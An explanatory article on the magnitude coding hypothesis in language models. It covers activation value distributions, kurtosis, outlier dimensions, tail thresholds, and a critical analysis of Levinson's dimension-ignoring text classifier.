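# Magnitude coding in language models: do extreme activation values carry meaning regardless of which dimension holds them?

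## What the magnitude coding hypothesis claims

Magnitude coding is the hypothesis that a language model stores some information in the size of its activation values, regardless of which dimensions hold the large ones. Matt Levinson proposed the term in this sense in an exploratory forum post in January 2025, after classifying sentences by subject and style using their activation values but not the dimensions that held them. There is still little direct evidence for the hypothesis. It also fits poorly with the most common account of how language models store information, in which the dimension holding a value matters as much as the value.

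### The numbers inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Each numbered position in the vector is a dimension. The numbering is the same for every text, so a researcher can ask whether dimension 3, for example, tends to have high values on Japanese text. Values can be positive or negative, and an extreme value is one far above or below most of the others.

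Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output to the vector it receives. The running total is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) define the stream as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model starts from) and the outputs of all earlier layers. They report that it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

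The norm of a vector is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Dividing a vector by its norm leaves its direction. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) splits activation vectors into norm and direction this way, and calls the norm "magnitude". This can be confusing because magnitude coding concerns the sizes of the individual values, whereas the norm is one number for the whole vector.

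On the common account, a model stores a feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is French") as a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a linear representation. If features 1 and 2 have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) revises the definition but keeps two requirements: features combine by addition, and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Suppose a feature has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and strength 5. It contributes (3, 4, 0, 0), and a weighted sum recovers the strength, since 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Swapping the 3 and the 4 would give 4.8 instead, because the two positions have different weights.

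A model can hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions are then only nearly perpendicular, so each active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of several others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found in small artificial networks that superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning seldom active, because interference is then rare.

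*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) derives that a vector's squared norm approximately equals the sum of its squared feature strengths if the features reconstruct the vector well and their directions are nearly perpendicular. So a long vector can mean that many ordinary linear features are active or that a few are very strong, and the norm alone is not enough to tell which.

### What Levinson proposed

Levinson suggested that extreme activation values "carry specific semantic or structural meaning regardless of their position". "Position" in his post means the dimension, which is the slot in the activation vector that holds the extreme value. In most writing on language models, the word refers to a token's place in the text.

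He called magnitude coding only a "potential" mechanism, and said the extreme values might instead hint at the geometric structures a model tends to use to store information. That second possibility is compatible with a conventional linear representation, and much of the difficulty in testing the hypothesis comes from distinguishing the two possibilities.

### Readings that ignore dimensions

"Regardless of position" needs an exact meaning before anyone can test it. Call any rule that turns an activation vector into a number or a label a reading, and write it f. Let P be a permutation, a rearrangement that moves the values of a vector into different slots without changing, adding or losing any. Then f ignores dimensions if

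f(Px) = f(x) for every activation vector x and every permutation P.

In mathematics, this property is called permutation invariance. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019), which studies networks whose inputs have no order, defines it the same way. The norm is permutation invariant because a sum of squares does not depend on the order of the squares. The maximum and the histogram of values are also permutation invariant, but a weighted sum with unequal weights is not.

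The vectors (9, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 9) are permutations of each other, since one is the other in reverse. A third vector, (8, 3, 3, 0), serves as a comparison.

| Reading | (9, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 9) | (8, 3, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | √82 ≈ 9.06 | √82 ≈ 9.06 | √82 ≈ 9.06 |
| Maximum | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Sorted values | 9, 1, 0, 0 | 9, 1, 0, 0 | 8, 3, 3, 0 |
| Weighted sum, weights 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12 | 38 | 23 |

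No reading that ignores dimensions can separate the first two vectors. Under a linear representation, they are very different because their dot product is 0, which means that their directions are perpendicular. The comparison vector has the same norm as the other two but a different maximum, so the sizes of individual values can carry information that the norm doesn't.

A permutation-invariant reading can use at most the sorted list of a vector's values. Two vectors with the same sorted values are permutations of each other, so any such reading gives the same result for both. A vector with 1,280 distinct values has 1,280 factorial arrangements, a number with more than 3,400 digits, and the reading cannot distinguish between them.

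Wagstaff and colleagues also prove that any continuous permutation-invariant function of M values can be computed by applying one function, which may return up to M numbers, to each value, adding up the results over all the values, and applying a second function to the totals. Levinson's basic score has this form, since he took the logarithm of each value's estimated probability under a text category and added up the logarithms.

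The mean, one of the readings in the table, ignores which dimension holds each value, but it is also a linear measurement. Because it weights every dimension equally, it measures the vector's strength along the direction with equal entries in every slot. *In Machina N400* (2025) ran 1,520 sentences, half of them with a final word that made no sense in context, through the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2, and summarized each layer's activations by their mean, median, variance, skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails). The mean alone was enough to detect the violations. This result is consistent with a magnitude code, but a linear feature lying partly along the equal-entries direction would also produce it.

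### Why the choice of coordinates matters

A reading that ignores which dimension holds each value can still depend on the coordinate system. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", because rotating every vector in it, and the layers' weight matrices to match, would produce a model that behaves identically. (They set aside the normalization layers, some versions of which depend slightly on the coordinates.) Rotation preserves a vector's norm but can remove its extreme values. For example, one rotation of four-dimensional space turns (9, 0, 1, 0) into (5, 5, 4, 4) and (0, 1, 0, 9) into (5, −5, −4, 4). The original vectors hold the same values in different positions, so a reading that ignores position can't separate them. After the rotation, neither vector contains a 9 and their values differ, so the same kind of reading can separate them.

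Except for the norm and quantities computed from it, magnitude coding is a claim about the particular coordinates in which training left the model. Those coordinates turn out to be unusual. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) treated the values of each activation vector as samples from one distribution, ignoring dimension, and computed the kurtosis. If features pointed in random directions, the kurtosis should be about 3, as for a bell curve. They found far heavier tails, and the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation. They tentatively attribute the heavy tails to Adam, the optimization algorithm that trained the model, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

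I take... 

### Three claims of rising strength

Levinson's sentence bundles together several things that could be true or false separately.

1. The prediction claim: someone who sees only the values of activation vectors, without their dimensions, can predict properties of the text.
2. The irreducibility claim: this prediction does not reduce to a few fixed dimensions, to the norm, or to simple statistics of the text.
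3. The use claim: the model's own later computation uses the signal.

The prediction claim is the easiest to satisfy. If a model marks upper-case text by writing a 9 into dimension 1, and never puts a 9 anywhere else, the maximum predicts upper case perfectly even though the code is an ordinary linear one tied to a single dimension. A classifier that ignores dimensions succeeds here only because the 9 never appears in any other dimension. Almost any linear feature with uneven entries will slightly change the histogram of values, so we should expect some success at prediction even if magnitude coding is false.

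To refute the prediction claim, a researcher would have to show that a flexible classifier given only the sorted values does no better than guessing on texts it was not trained on, while a classifier also given the dimensions does well on the same texts. Showing that one summary, such as the maximum, fails would not be enough, because another function of the same values might work.

The irreducibility claim is where magnitude coding starts to say something distinctive, and three rival explanations stand against it.

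The obvious alternative to magnitude coding is that the meaning belongs to a few fixed dimensions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the established observation that transformers concentrate large activations in a small set of dimensions that hardly changes with the input. If the predictive extremes always occur in the same few dimensions, this alternative may be right. The magnitude coding hypothesis fails if prediction accuracy drops to chance when a researcher deletes those dimensions.

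The claim also fails if a vector's length, or norm, predicts as well on its own as the full set of values. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained linear classifiers on four concept datasets and found that the norm by itself stayed near chance, while vectors rescaled to length 1 did about as well as the originals. This is some evidence against a code in the norm, but it doesn't test for a code in the individual values, because rescaling preserves their relative sizes. For example, (9, 0, 1, 0) becomes roughly (0.99, 0, 0.11, 0), and its first value is still by far the largest.

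The remaining rival explanation is that the activation values reflect only simple facts about the text. Japanese sentences consist of different tokens from English ones, for example, and may also differ in length. If such facts predict the category as well as the activation values do, the values need not hold anything more interesting. *Fresh in memory* (2025) suggests a way to handle such confounds. It trained a probe (a small classifier that takes activations as input) to detect how recently information had appeared in a model's training. It then retrained the probe on a subset balanced for simple statistics, with a random subset of equal size for comparison. The statistics included the norm, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of each activation vector. These are permutation-invariant readings, which the study treated as confounds to rule out.

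The use claim requires a different kind of evidence. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that probing reveals what information is present in a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, a researcher has to intervene, for example through activation patching, which involves copying an activation vector from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes.

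There is some reason to expect the use claim to fail. A layer reads the residual stream through a weight matrix, which computes many weighted sums with unequal weights, so the results depend on which dimension holds which value. Normalization layers are a partial exception, since they rescale the vector by a measure of its overall size. A transformer could also detect extreme values regardless of dimension by using an MLP layer, the part of a transformer block made of simple neurons. The layer could give each dimension its own neuron that responds only above some threshold, and then add up the responses. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the plain version of this detector would occupy a quarter of the layer, or half if it also had to catch negative extremes. That is a large share of the layer for one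 signal, though a model might find a method that needs fewer neurons.

Two results would refute the use claim. First, the model's behavior might not shift accordingly when a researcher changes the extreme values enough to flip the classifier's prediction while keeping the vector's other features the same. Second, the behavior might shift, but in a way that depends on which dimensions hold the extreme values, so that moving a large value to a different dimension removes or changes its effect on the output. In that case, the model would be using an ordinary code tied to dimensions.

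<!-- Editing note: delete the stray fragment "I take..." that stands just before the heading "Three claims of rising strength". -->

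## Measuring how activation values are distributed

To test the prediction claim, researchers start by making a histogram of activation values. They run text through a model, record the activation vectors at one layer and pool the values, ignoring which dimension held each one. If magnitude coding is real, the pooled distribution should contain tail values (values far from the bulk), and its shape should differ between kinds of text. Researchers have found both, but an ordinary code tied to a few dimensions would produce the same results, so the histogram alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

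### Choosing the model, layer and tokens

Collecting activation values is routine. *ICA Lens* (2026) sampled one million residual stream vectors from each model, at random token positions in a public text collection. The model was also run on the text before each position, since a vector depends on its context. For a model with 768 dimensions, such as GPT-2 Small, a sample of that size contains 768 million values.

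The shape of the histogram depends on where in the model the values come from. Plots of Llama-3-8B in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) show a bell shape for values entering the attention and MLP layers, and a sharper peak with heavier tails for values inside those layers. Normalization layers also change the shape. Kaul, Ma and colleagues point out in *From Attention to Activation* (2024) that the normalization layers in GPT-2 and Llama multiply each dimension by its own learned factor. A histogram taken just after normalization is therefore not comparable with one of the residual stream.

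*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) compares cases where Llama2-7B answers from the text in its prompt with cases where it answers from what it learned in training. The residual stream values are more skewed when the model answers from the prompt, but only from the 17th layer on.

The choice of tokens can matter even more, because the first token of a text can have much larger activation values than the rest. In a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2-style model that Kaul and colleagues trained, the largest value in the first token's vector averaged about 56,800 across layers, against about 7,050 for later tokens. First tokens account for one vector in ten in a corpus of ten-token sentences, but one in a thousand in a corpus of 1,000-token documents. Two categories of text could therefore have different tails just because their sentences differ in length.

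### From a bell curve to heavier tails

Levinson's work on activation values grew out of a survey of GPT-2 internals that appeared online in January 2023. The survey plotted histograms of GPT-2 Medium's residual stream values over a sequence of tokens, one after the first attention layer and one deep in the network. Both looked "nearly Gaussian" (close to a bell curve), apart from some extreme outliers. One would expect a bell curve if each value were the sum of many small, unrelated contributions. The survey did not explain the outliers, but found that they stayed in the same dimensions across tokens and layers.

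One reader fitted exponential decays to the published plots and found that they matched better than a bell curve. Another reported, from unpublished work, that activation tails fall off at a rate between e^(−x²) and e^(−x), usually closer to e^(−x). This reader recommended the logistic distribution instead, which looks much like a bell curve near the center but has tails that shrink like e^(−x).

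The choice of distribution strongly affects whether an extreme value looks like an anomaly or a routine occurrence. Under a bell curve, about 2 values in a billion lie more than six standard deviations from the mean. Under a logistic distribution with the same standard deviation, about 4 in 100,000 do. For 768-dimensional vectors, this works out to one such value in every 660,000 vectors under the bell curve and one in every 35 under the logistic.

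In late 2024, Levinson checked this on GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large and on three models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 200 sentences for each of the 120 combinations of ten subjects and twelve attributes, such as a tone or a language. For each combination and layer, he pooled the residual stream values and fitted a range of standard distributions to them.

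In the Pythia models, the logistic distribution or a close relative fitted best 85% of the time. GPT-2 had heavier tails, and a t-distribution fitted best in 37% of cases, with logistic-type curves fitting best in most of the others. The t-distribution is a bell-shaped curve whose tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets lower. One layer, the final layer of the smallest Pythia model, matched none of these shapes and had two peaks of nearly equal size.

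Dotzel, Chen and colleagues independently found heavy tails while looking for compact number formats for neural networks (*Learning from Students*, 2024). They profiled 30 networks and compared the best-fitting normal and t-distributions. The t-distribution fit the activations better for every language model in their main comparison, from BERT to Mistral-7B. For LLaMA2-7B, the fitted degrees of freedom averaged about 3, which means very heavy tails.

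These results make a bell curve unlikely, but they don't establish that activations follow any particular formula. The best fit is only the best of the curves tried. With samples this large, a statistical test could detect even a tiny mismatch with any of them. Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, skipped formal normality tests on their 224,970 BERT vectors for this reason.

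More strikingly, Levinson found secondary modes, small extra peaks on both sides of the main one. He drew a smooth curve through each histogram and ran a peak-finding program on it, with settings that made the program more likely to miss a real peak than to report a false one. Models differed in which side had more of these peaks. The number on the right stayed fairly constant through the layers, while the number on the left tended to fall with depth. In GPT-2 Medium, the leftmost peak's typical distance from the center differed between early and later layers.

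Activation distributions for Japanese sentences had the clearest secondary peaks across the models, especially in early layers. Levinson judged this by eye and did not measure it. He suggested that the peaks might reflect separate channels for handling Japanese.

Others have described activations as having a single peak. *Expected Attention* (2025), for instance, reports that values just before the MLP layers are mostly single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. This need not conflict with Levinson's side peaks, which are so small that they are visible only when one zooms in on the tails.

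### How pooling can create side peaks

Side peaks can appear even if no dimension behaves strangely. Each vector contributes exactly one value per dimension, so every dimension has equal weight in the pooled distribution. If pⱼ(x) is the density of values in dimension j, and there are d dimensions, the pooled density is their average:

p(x) = [p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p_d(x)] / d

Suppose the values in each dimension follow a bell curve. If all the curves have the same center, their average has one peak. If a few have centers far from the others, each of those can add its own peak.

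In a hypothetical model with 768 dimensions, 765 have values with mean 0, two have mean 12, and one has mean −12, all with standard deviation 1. A sample of 100,000 tokens gives 76.8 million values, of which 200,000 cluster around 12 and 100,000 around −12. The peak at 12 is about 1/383 as high as the main peak, and the one at −12 is 1/765 as high. Both would be invisible on an ordinary plot, but zooming in would reveal a small peak on each side, much as Levinson described.

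With these numbers, a single dimension must have a mean of about 4.7 to create a separate peak. If its mean is closer to the main peak, it only thickens that peak's tail.

The assumptions are fairly close to what researchers have measured. Wang and colleagues found that each of BERT's 768 dimensions roughly follows a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reported that in each of four models with 768 dimensions, a few dimensions had means far from zero. In the final layer of XLNet, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three dimensions accounted for about 81% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way). Dimensions like these, which hold extreme values for most inputs, are called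 outlier dimensions.

A pooled histogram can't show whether extreme values stay in the same dimensions from token to token. A second model could have two values near 12 and one near −12 for every token, like the model in the worked example, but in three dimensions picked at random for each token. Its pooled distribution would be identical to the first model's. The second model is what a code independent of dimensions might look like, while the first just has three unusual dimensions.

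The Japanese result has the same ambiguity. If Japanese text raised the mean of one outlier dimension from 12 to 14, a new side peak would appear for Japanese, even though the code was tied to that dimension. Levinson's 2024 post does not report which dimensions supplied the values in the side peaks. A researcher could find out with little extra work by recording which dimension each value came from and counting how often each dimension occurs within a peak.

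### Kurtosis and the privileged basis

The kurtosis, or heaviness of the tails, of a set of values x with mean m is

kurtosis = average of (x − m)⁴ / [average of (x − m)²]²

Kurtosis gives extreme values great weight because it raises each value's difference from the mean to the fourth power. A normal distribution has kurtosis 3 whatever its width, and a logistic distribution has 4.2. Some authors subtract 3 so that a normal distribution scores 0, and call the result excess kurtosis, as *KurTail* (2025) explains.

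In the worked example, the 765 ordinary dimensions have kurtosis 3 on their own. Adding the other three raises it to about 36, even though they make up only 0.4% of the dimensions. Differences in spread between dimensions also raise kurtosis. If every dimension follows a bell curve with mean 0, but half have standard deviation 1 and half have 3, the pooled kurtosis is 3 × 41 / 25 ≈ 4.9, which is above the logistic's 4.2. So the move from a bell curve to a logistic one might come from pooling unequal bell curves. A commenter on the 2023 survey made a similar point about the t-distribution, which is a mixture of bell curves with the same center but different widths.

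Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis of each token's vector and averaged the results, instead of pooling all the values at once. This avoids mixing long vectors with short ones, but still pools values from different dimensions. A random direction in a space with many dimensions is, apart from its length, a list of independent draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Adding features that point in random directions adds bell curves together, and the sum is again a bell curve, so its kurtosis should also be 3. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore implies that some coordinates are special, which is what a privileged basis means. But a kurtosis of 3 can also occur in a privileged basis if the features' strengths happen to follow a bell curve.

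To find out what makes those coordinates special, the team tested the obvious explanations on a model with 200 million parameters. They first replaced LayerNorm with a version that does not depend on the coordinates, but the tails stayed as heavy or became slightly heavier. To test whether rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic were responsible, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, so that the layers no longer shared the stream's coordinates. These models performed as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. This left Adam, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, as the main suspected cause.

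Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler algorithm that treats all directions alike. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul and colleagues saw a similar gap in a 130-million-parameter GPT-2, with a kurtosis of 140 under Adam and 3.2 under plain SGD. They also built a variant of Adam called OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients into random coordinates before computing the averages. OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis to 3.0, and the model predicted text almost exactly as well as before.

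Adam is probably the main cause, but Kaul and colleagues' results suggest it is not the only one. They got the kurtosis of 3.0 only when they combined OrthoAdam with a modified attention mechanism and a normalization layer that uses one scale for all dimensions. When they put standard LayerNorm back, the kurtosis was 188 even with OrthoAdam.

This matters for magnitude coding because the extreme values might be a by-product of training. *S2D* (2026) argues that they are mostly artifacts of the optimizer rather than something the model needs. The OrthoAdam result supports the claim that the model does not need them, because if a model without outliers predicts text equally well, modeling language does not require a code in extreme values. A model trained with Adam might still use its extreme values once it has them. It would be informative to train matched models with Adam and OrthoAdam and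 try to classify text from the pooled values of each, but nobody appears to have done this.

### Setting a threshold for tail values

Any experiment that deletes or moves tail values needs a rule for where the tail begins. Elhage and colleagues used a fixed threshold, counting a value as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6. In a sample of about 131,000 tokens, 20 to 60 of a typical layer's 1,280 dimensions exceeded this threshold at least once. They found that other thresholds gave similar results in their models.

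A fixed cutoff for extreme activations does not carry over from one model to another. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest absolute activation in 27 versions of open models from eight families, each run on the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens). The maximum ranged from the low hundreds to 696,320. In 22 of the 24 models in the main analysis, it occurred in the residual stream.

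The table gives the largest value for five of these models, each at the layer Chen and colleagues chose to represent it. The median is of the absolute values in the same activation vector, and the ratios are calculated from these two numbers.

| Model | Largest absolute value | Median absolute value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.719 | 184 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,616 |
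| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,849 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,318 |

A threshold of 6 would label more than half of the values in the Gemma vector as extreme. A threshold of 1,000 would suit Gemma better, but no value in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would reach it. Parameter count alone does not explain the differences. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B have similar numbers of parameters, but Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only part of its network for each token, and Qwen3-32B's peak is 23 times as high. The two peaks are almost the same relative to the median.

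One threshold may not work even for every layer and training stage of a single model. Chen and colleagues found that the peaks jump in early layers and then stay high in some models, but grow gradually with depth in others. The peaks can also change during training. In Ling-mini, the maximum rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

Some earlier work on massive activations, which are very extreme values that appear only at particular tokens, required a value to exceed 100 and be more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in its vector. By this rule, 20 of the 24 models had massive activations. Qwen2.5-1.5B did not, despite its peak of 7,968, because the other values in the vector were large too. The rule is useful for finding the most extreme values but too strict for studying secondary modes, which can lie much closer to the center.

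Outliers inflate the standard deviation, so a threshold set in standard deviations can miss values that are extreme for an ordinary dimension. In XLNet's final layer, a single dimension with a mean of 180 raises the standard deviation of the pooled values from about 0.77 to about 6.5, which puts a six-standard-deviation threshold near 39. A value of 5 in an ordinary dimension would fall far below that threshold, even though it is more than six times the dimension's usual spread. Multiples of the median absolute value avoid this problem, since a few outliers hardly move the median.

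Percentiles also avoid this problem, and they make models easier to compare. For each model and layer, the researcher might define the tail as the most extreme 1% of values in a mixed sample of text, and apply the same threshold to every category. Setting a new percentile threshold for each category would hide differences in tail size, because every category would have exactly 1% of its values in the tail. Separate thresholds for high and low values also make sense, since Levinson's side peaks were not symmetric.

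The choice of percentile can change what a test measures. In the 768-dimension example, a 1% threshold selects seven or eight values per vector, and on average three come from the shifted dimensions. A 0.1% threshold selects less than one value per vector on average, and nearly all the selected values come from the three shifted dimensions. A classifier given only those values would mostly be using three fixed dimensions. Testing several thresholds would show whether the signal extends beyond such dimensions.

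## Classifying text from activation values without their dimensions

If the histogram of activation values differs between kinds of text, a classifier should be able to guess the kind of text from the values alone. Levinson's January 2025 experiment is still the only known direct test of the prediction claim. His classifier did clearly better than guessing without information about which dimension held each value. Extreme values alone often worked better than all the values together, but that result is harder to interpret because he changed the scoring method at the same time.

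### Sentences and models

Levinson reused the sentences from *Beyond Gaussian*, his 2024 post on the shape of activation distributions. They cover 120 pairs of a subject, such as economics or American football, and an attribute, such as "in Japanese", "in all upper case" or "in an angry tone". Each pair has 200 sentences, of which he used 160 for training and 40 for testing.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the sentences, and 200 answers to one request are likely to resemble each other. The test sentences may therefore be unusually similar to the training sentences, and the scores might be lower on text written by people.

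He also used the same six models, including three Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Levinson mentions "many hundreds" of values per layer, which suggests one activation vector per sentence at each layer. He does not say whether that vector comes from the last token or is an average over the sentence. An average would shrink any extreme value that appears at only one token. His code on GitHub should show which he used.

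### The scoring rule

For every model, layer and pair, Levinson estimated how common each activation value was in the training sentences. He used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every training value and averages the curves:

p(v) = [K(v − v₁) + K(v − v₂) + … + K(v − vₙ)] / n

Here v₁ to vₙ are the training values and K is a bell curve of a chosen width. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so there are 12 × 120 = 1,440 densities. With one vector per sentence, each density is estimated from 160 × 768 = 122,880 values.

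The width of the small bell curves affects how much detail remains. For a sample of this size, a common default makes them about a tenth as wide as the standard deviation of the values. The standard deviation in XLNet's final layer is so inflated that this default would make the curves almost as wide as the whole spread of an ordinary dimension, smoothing away fine detail near the center. Levinson does not report the width he used.

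To classify a test sentence, he looked up each of its values in a pair's densities, took the logarithms and added them up:

score(a, b) = Σ_ℓ Σ_i log[p_{a,b,ℓ}(x_{ℓ,i}) + ε]

In this formula, a is a subject, b is an attribute, ℓ runs over the layers, and x_{ℓ,i} is the sentence's value in dimension i at layer ℓ. The predicted pair is the one with the highest score. The index i is used only to count each value once. All dimensions at a layer share the same density, so shuffling the values within a layer doesn't change the scores.

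Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which assumes that the values are independent. They are far from independent, because the residual stream is a running total and a value that is large after one layer usually stays large after the next. The rule therefore counts much of the same evidence repeatedly, and its scores exaggerate how certain the prediction is, though the ranking of the pairs can still be useful.

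The small number ε keeps the logarithm defined where a density is zero. Levinson doesn't give its size, which could matter a lot. If ε were 10⁻¹⁰, a value far outside the range of a pair's training values would score about −23, while an ordinary value often scores nearly the same under every pair. A few extreme values could then decide the prediction even when the classifier uses the full vector.

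### One sentence scored by hand

Suppose a sentence has just three activation values at one layer: 0.1, −1.0 and 6.0. The candidate classes are Japanese and English. The densities below are invented, and ε is small enough to ignore.

| Value | Density, Japanese | Density, English | Log, Japanese | Log, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | −1.02 | −0.92 |
| −1.0 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −1.51 | −1.43 |
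| 6.0 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | −5.52 | −7.60 |
| Total | | | −8.06 | −9.94 |

Japanese scores higher by about 1.9. The two values near the center slightly favor English, but they are outweighed by the 6.0, which is eight times as common in the Japanese training text as in the English. The result would be the same whichever dimension held the 6.0, even if every 6.0 in the Japanese training text had come from a different dimension.

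### Results compared with chance

Levinson reported F1 scores, which combine two ways of being right. Precision is the share of sentences given a label that really belong to that class. Recall is the share of the class's sentences that receive the label. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The test set has 480 sentences about economics. If a classifier labeled 300 sentences "economics" and 120 of those labels were right, its precision would be 0.40, its recall 0.25 and its F1 about 0.31.

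He scored subjects and attributes separately. If the true attribute was "in all lower case", any prediction with that attribute counted as correct, whatever its subject.

With K equally common classes, random guessing gives each class an F1 of about 1/K. A classifier that always guesses the same class gets an F1 of 2/(K + 1) on that class and 0 on the others. No strategy that ignores the text can be expected to score above 2/(K + 1) on any class.

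| Task | Classes | Test sentences per class | F1, random guessing | F1, class guessed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 10 | 480 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Attribute | 12 | 400 | 0.083 | 0.15 |
| Subject and attribute together | 120 | 40 | 0.0083 | 0.017 |

Many of Levinson's subject scores were between 0.2 and 0.35. These are too low for a practical classifier, but they are 2 to 3.5 times the score expected from random guessing. They also exceed 0.18, so overuse of certain labels can't fully explain them. With 480 test sentences per subject, they are also unlikely to be due to luck.

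The attributes varied much more. Japanese had very high F1 scores in all six models, while Spanish and all upper case had moderately high ones. Levinson wrote that upper case "behaved almost like a language". All lower case was easier to recognize than most of the remaining attributes, but he thought its pattern was closer to ordinary English.

He took this as a sign that models represent languages in structurally distinct ways. But the classifier shows only that the languages' histograms differ, and they could differ because of tokens or sentence length.

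### Prediction sinks

Levinson also made confusion matrices, tables with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. In every model, a few pairs had bright columns because the classifier assigned them sentences from many other classes. He called these pairs "prediction sinks". The misclassified sentences came from a wide range of subjects, but the problem was less pronounced for attributes.

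Sinks can inflate a subject's F1 score. Effective altruism and American football had the highest F1 scores across models, and Levinson noted that these scores were partly related to the sinks. A classifier that ignores the text and guesses one subject 30% of the time would have a recall of 0.30 and a precision of 0.10 for that subject. Its F1 would be 0.15, which is 50% better than guessing all subjects equally often.

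Levinson left the sinks unexplained, but the scoring rule is a plausible cause. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers and 1,280 dimensions, so one vector per layer gives 46,080 values per sentence. Most of them lie near the center of the distribution, where all the classes have similar densities. If one pair's density is 0.1% too high there, that pair's score rises by about 0.001 per value, or up to 46 points per sentence, regardless of what the sentence is about. The pair's density must be lower somewhere else, since every density has a total area of 1, but that reduces its score only on sentences with values in that region.

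An unusually wide density could also create a sink. A value of 6 scores about 12.8 points lower under a bell curve with standard deviation 1 than under one with standard deviation 2, enough to cancel the evidence from about 40 ordinary values drawn from the narrower curve. A pair whose training sentences contained some odd values would therefore attract odd sentences from every class.

The sinks were much weaker when Levinson used only tail values. The first explanation predicts this, because dropping the central values removes thousands of small, shared errors. Anyone with the code could check both explanations by comparing the densities of the sink pairs with those of the other pairs.

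### Why tail values alone did better

In a second run, Levinson kept only the values in the small side peaks, typically tens of values per layer out of many hundreds. In four of the six models, this raised the average F1 by 0.03 for subject and 0.06 for attribute. In Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, classification from these values failed almost entirely.

These averages leave out the two models that failed. The average subject score across all six models would have risen only if each failed model's score had fallen by less than 0.06. A fall from 0.20 to chance would be a drop of 0.10, so the six-model average probably went down.

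The central values may well carry information that this particular rule failed to use, so the four successes don't show where the information is. The full vector includes the tail values, so an ideal classifier could ignore the rest and would never do worse with the full vector than with the tails alone. If removing the central values improves the results, the classifier was using them badly.

The two runs also used different rules. The number of tail values varies from sentence to sentence, so Levinson replaced the sum at each layer with the mean. This changes how much each layer counts for tail values, but it would have made no difference to the first run, where every layer contributes the same number of values.

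Suppose one layer has 40 tail values that each favor Japanese by 0.1, and another has 5 that each favor English by 0.3. Summing these favors Japanese, 4.0 to 1.5, but averaging within each layer favors English, 0.3 to 0.1. Some of the improvement might therefore come from weighting the layers equally.

In the second run, Levinson also gave a layer the minimum score, log ε, if it had three or fewer tail values. The effect of this rule depends on how he drew the boundary of the tail, which he doesn't fully specify. If all pairs shared one boundary, they would all receive the minimum score, and the layer would not affect the prediction. If each pair had its own boundary, one pair could receive the minimum score while others did not, and with a tiny ε, that score alone could rule the pair out.

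This might explain the two failures, for which Levinson had no clear reason. The Pythia models had lighter tails than GPT-2, and the two smaller ones have 768 and 1,024 dimensions, compared with 2,048 in Pythia-1b. These smaller models could have had too few tail values at most layers. GPT-2 Small has only 768 dimensions, but its heavier tails might have given it enough. Counting how often each model received the minimum score would test this guess.

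Leaving values out also gives classes with heavy tails an advantage on every sentence that has tail values, because a class with more tail values has higher tail densities. If one class has twice as many tail values as another, spread over the same range, each tail value in a sentence adds an extra 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) to that class's total before averaging. A correct calculation would either rescale the densities to cover only the tail or also score how many values fell outside it. Levinson describes neither step.

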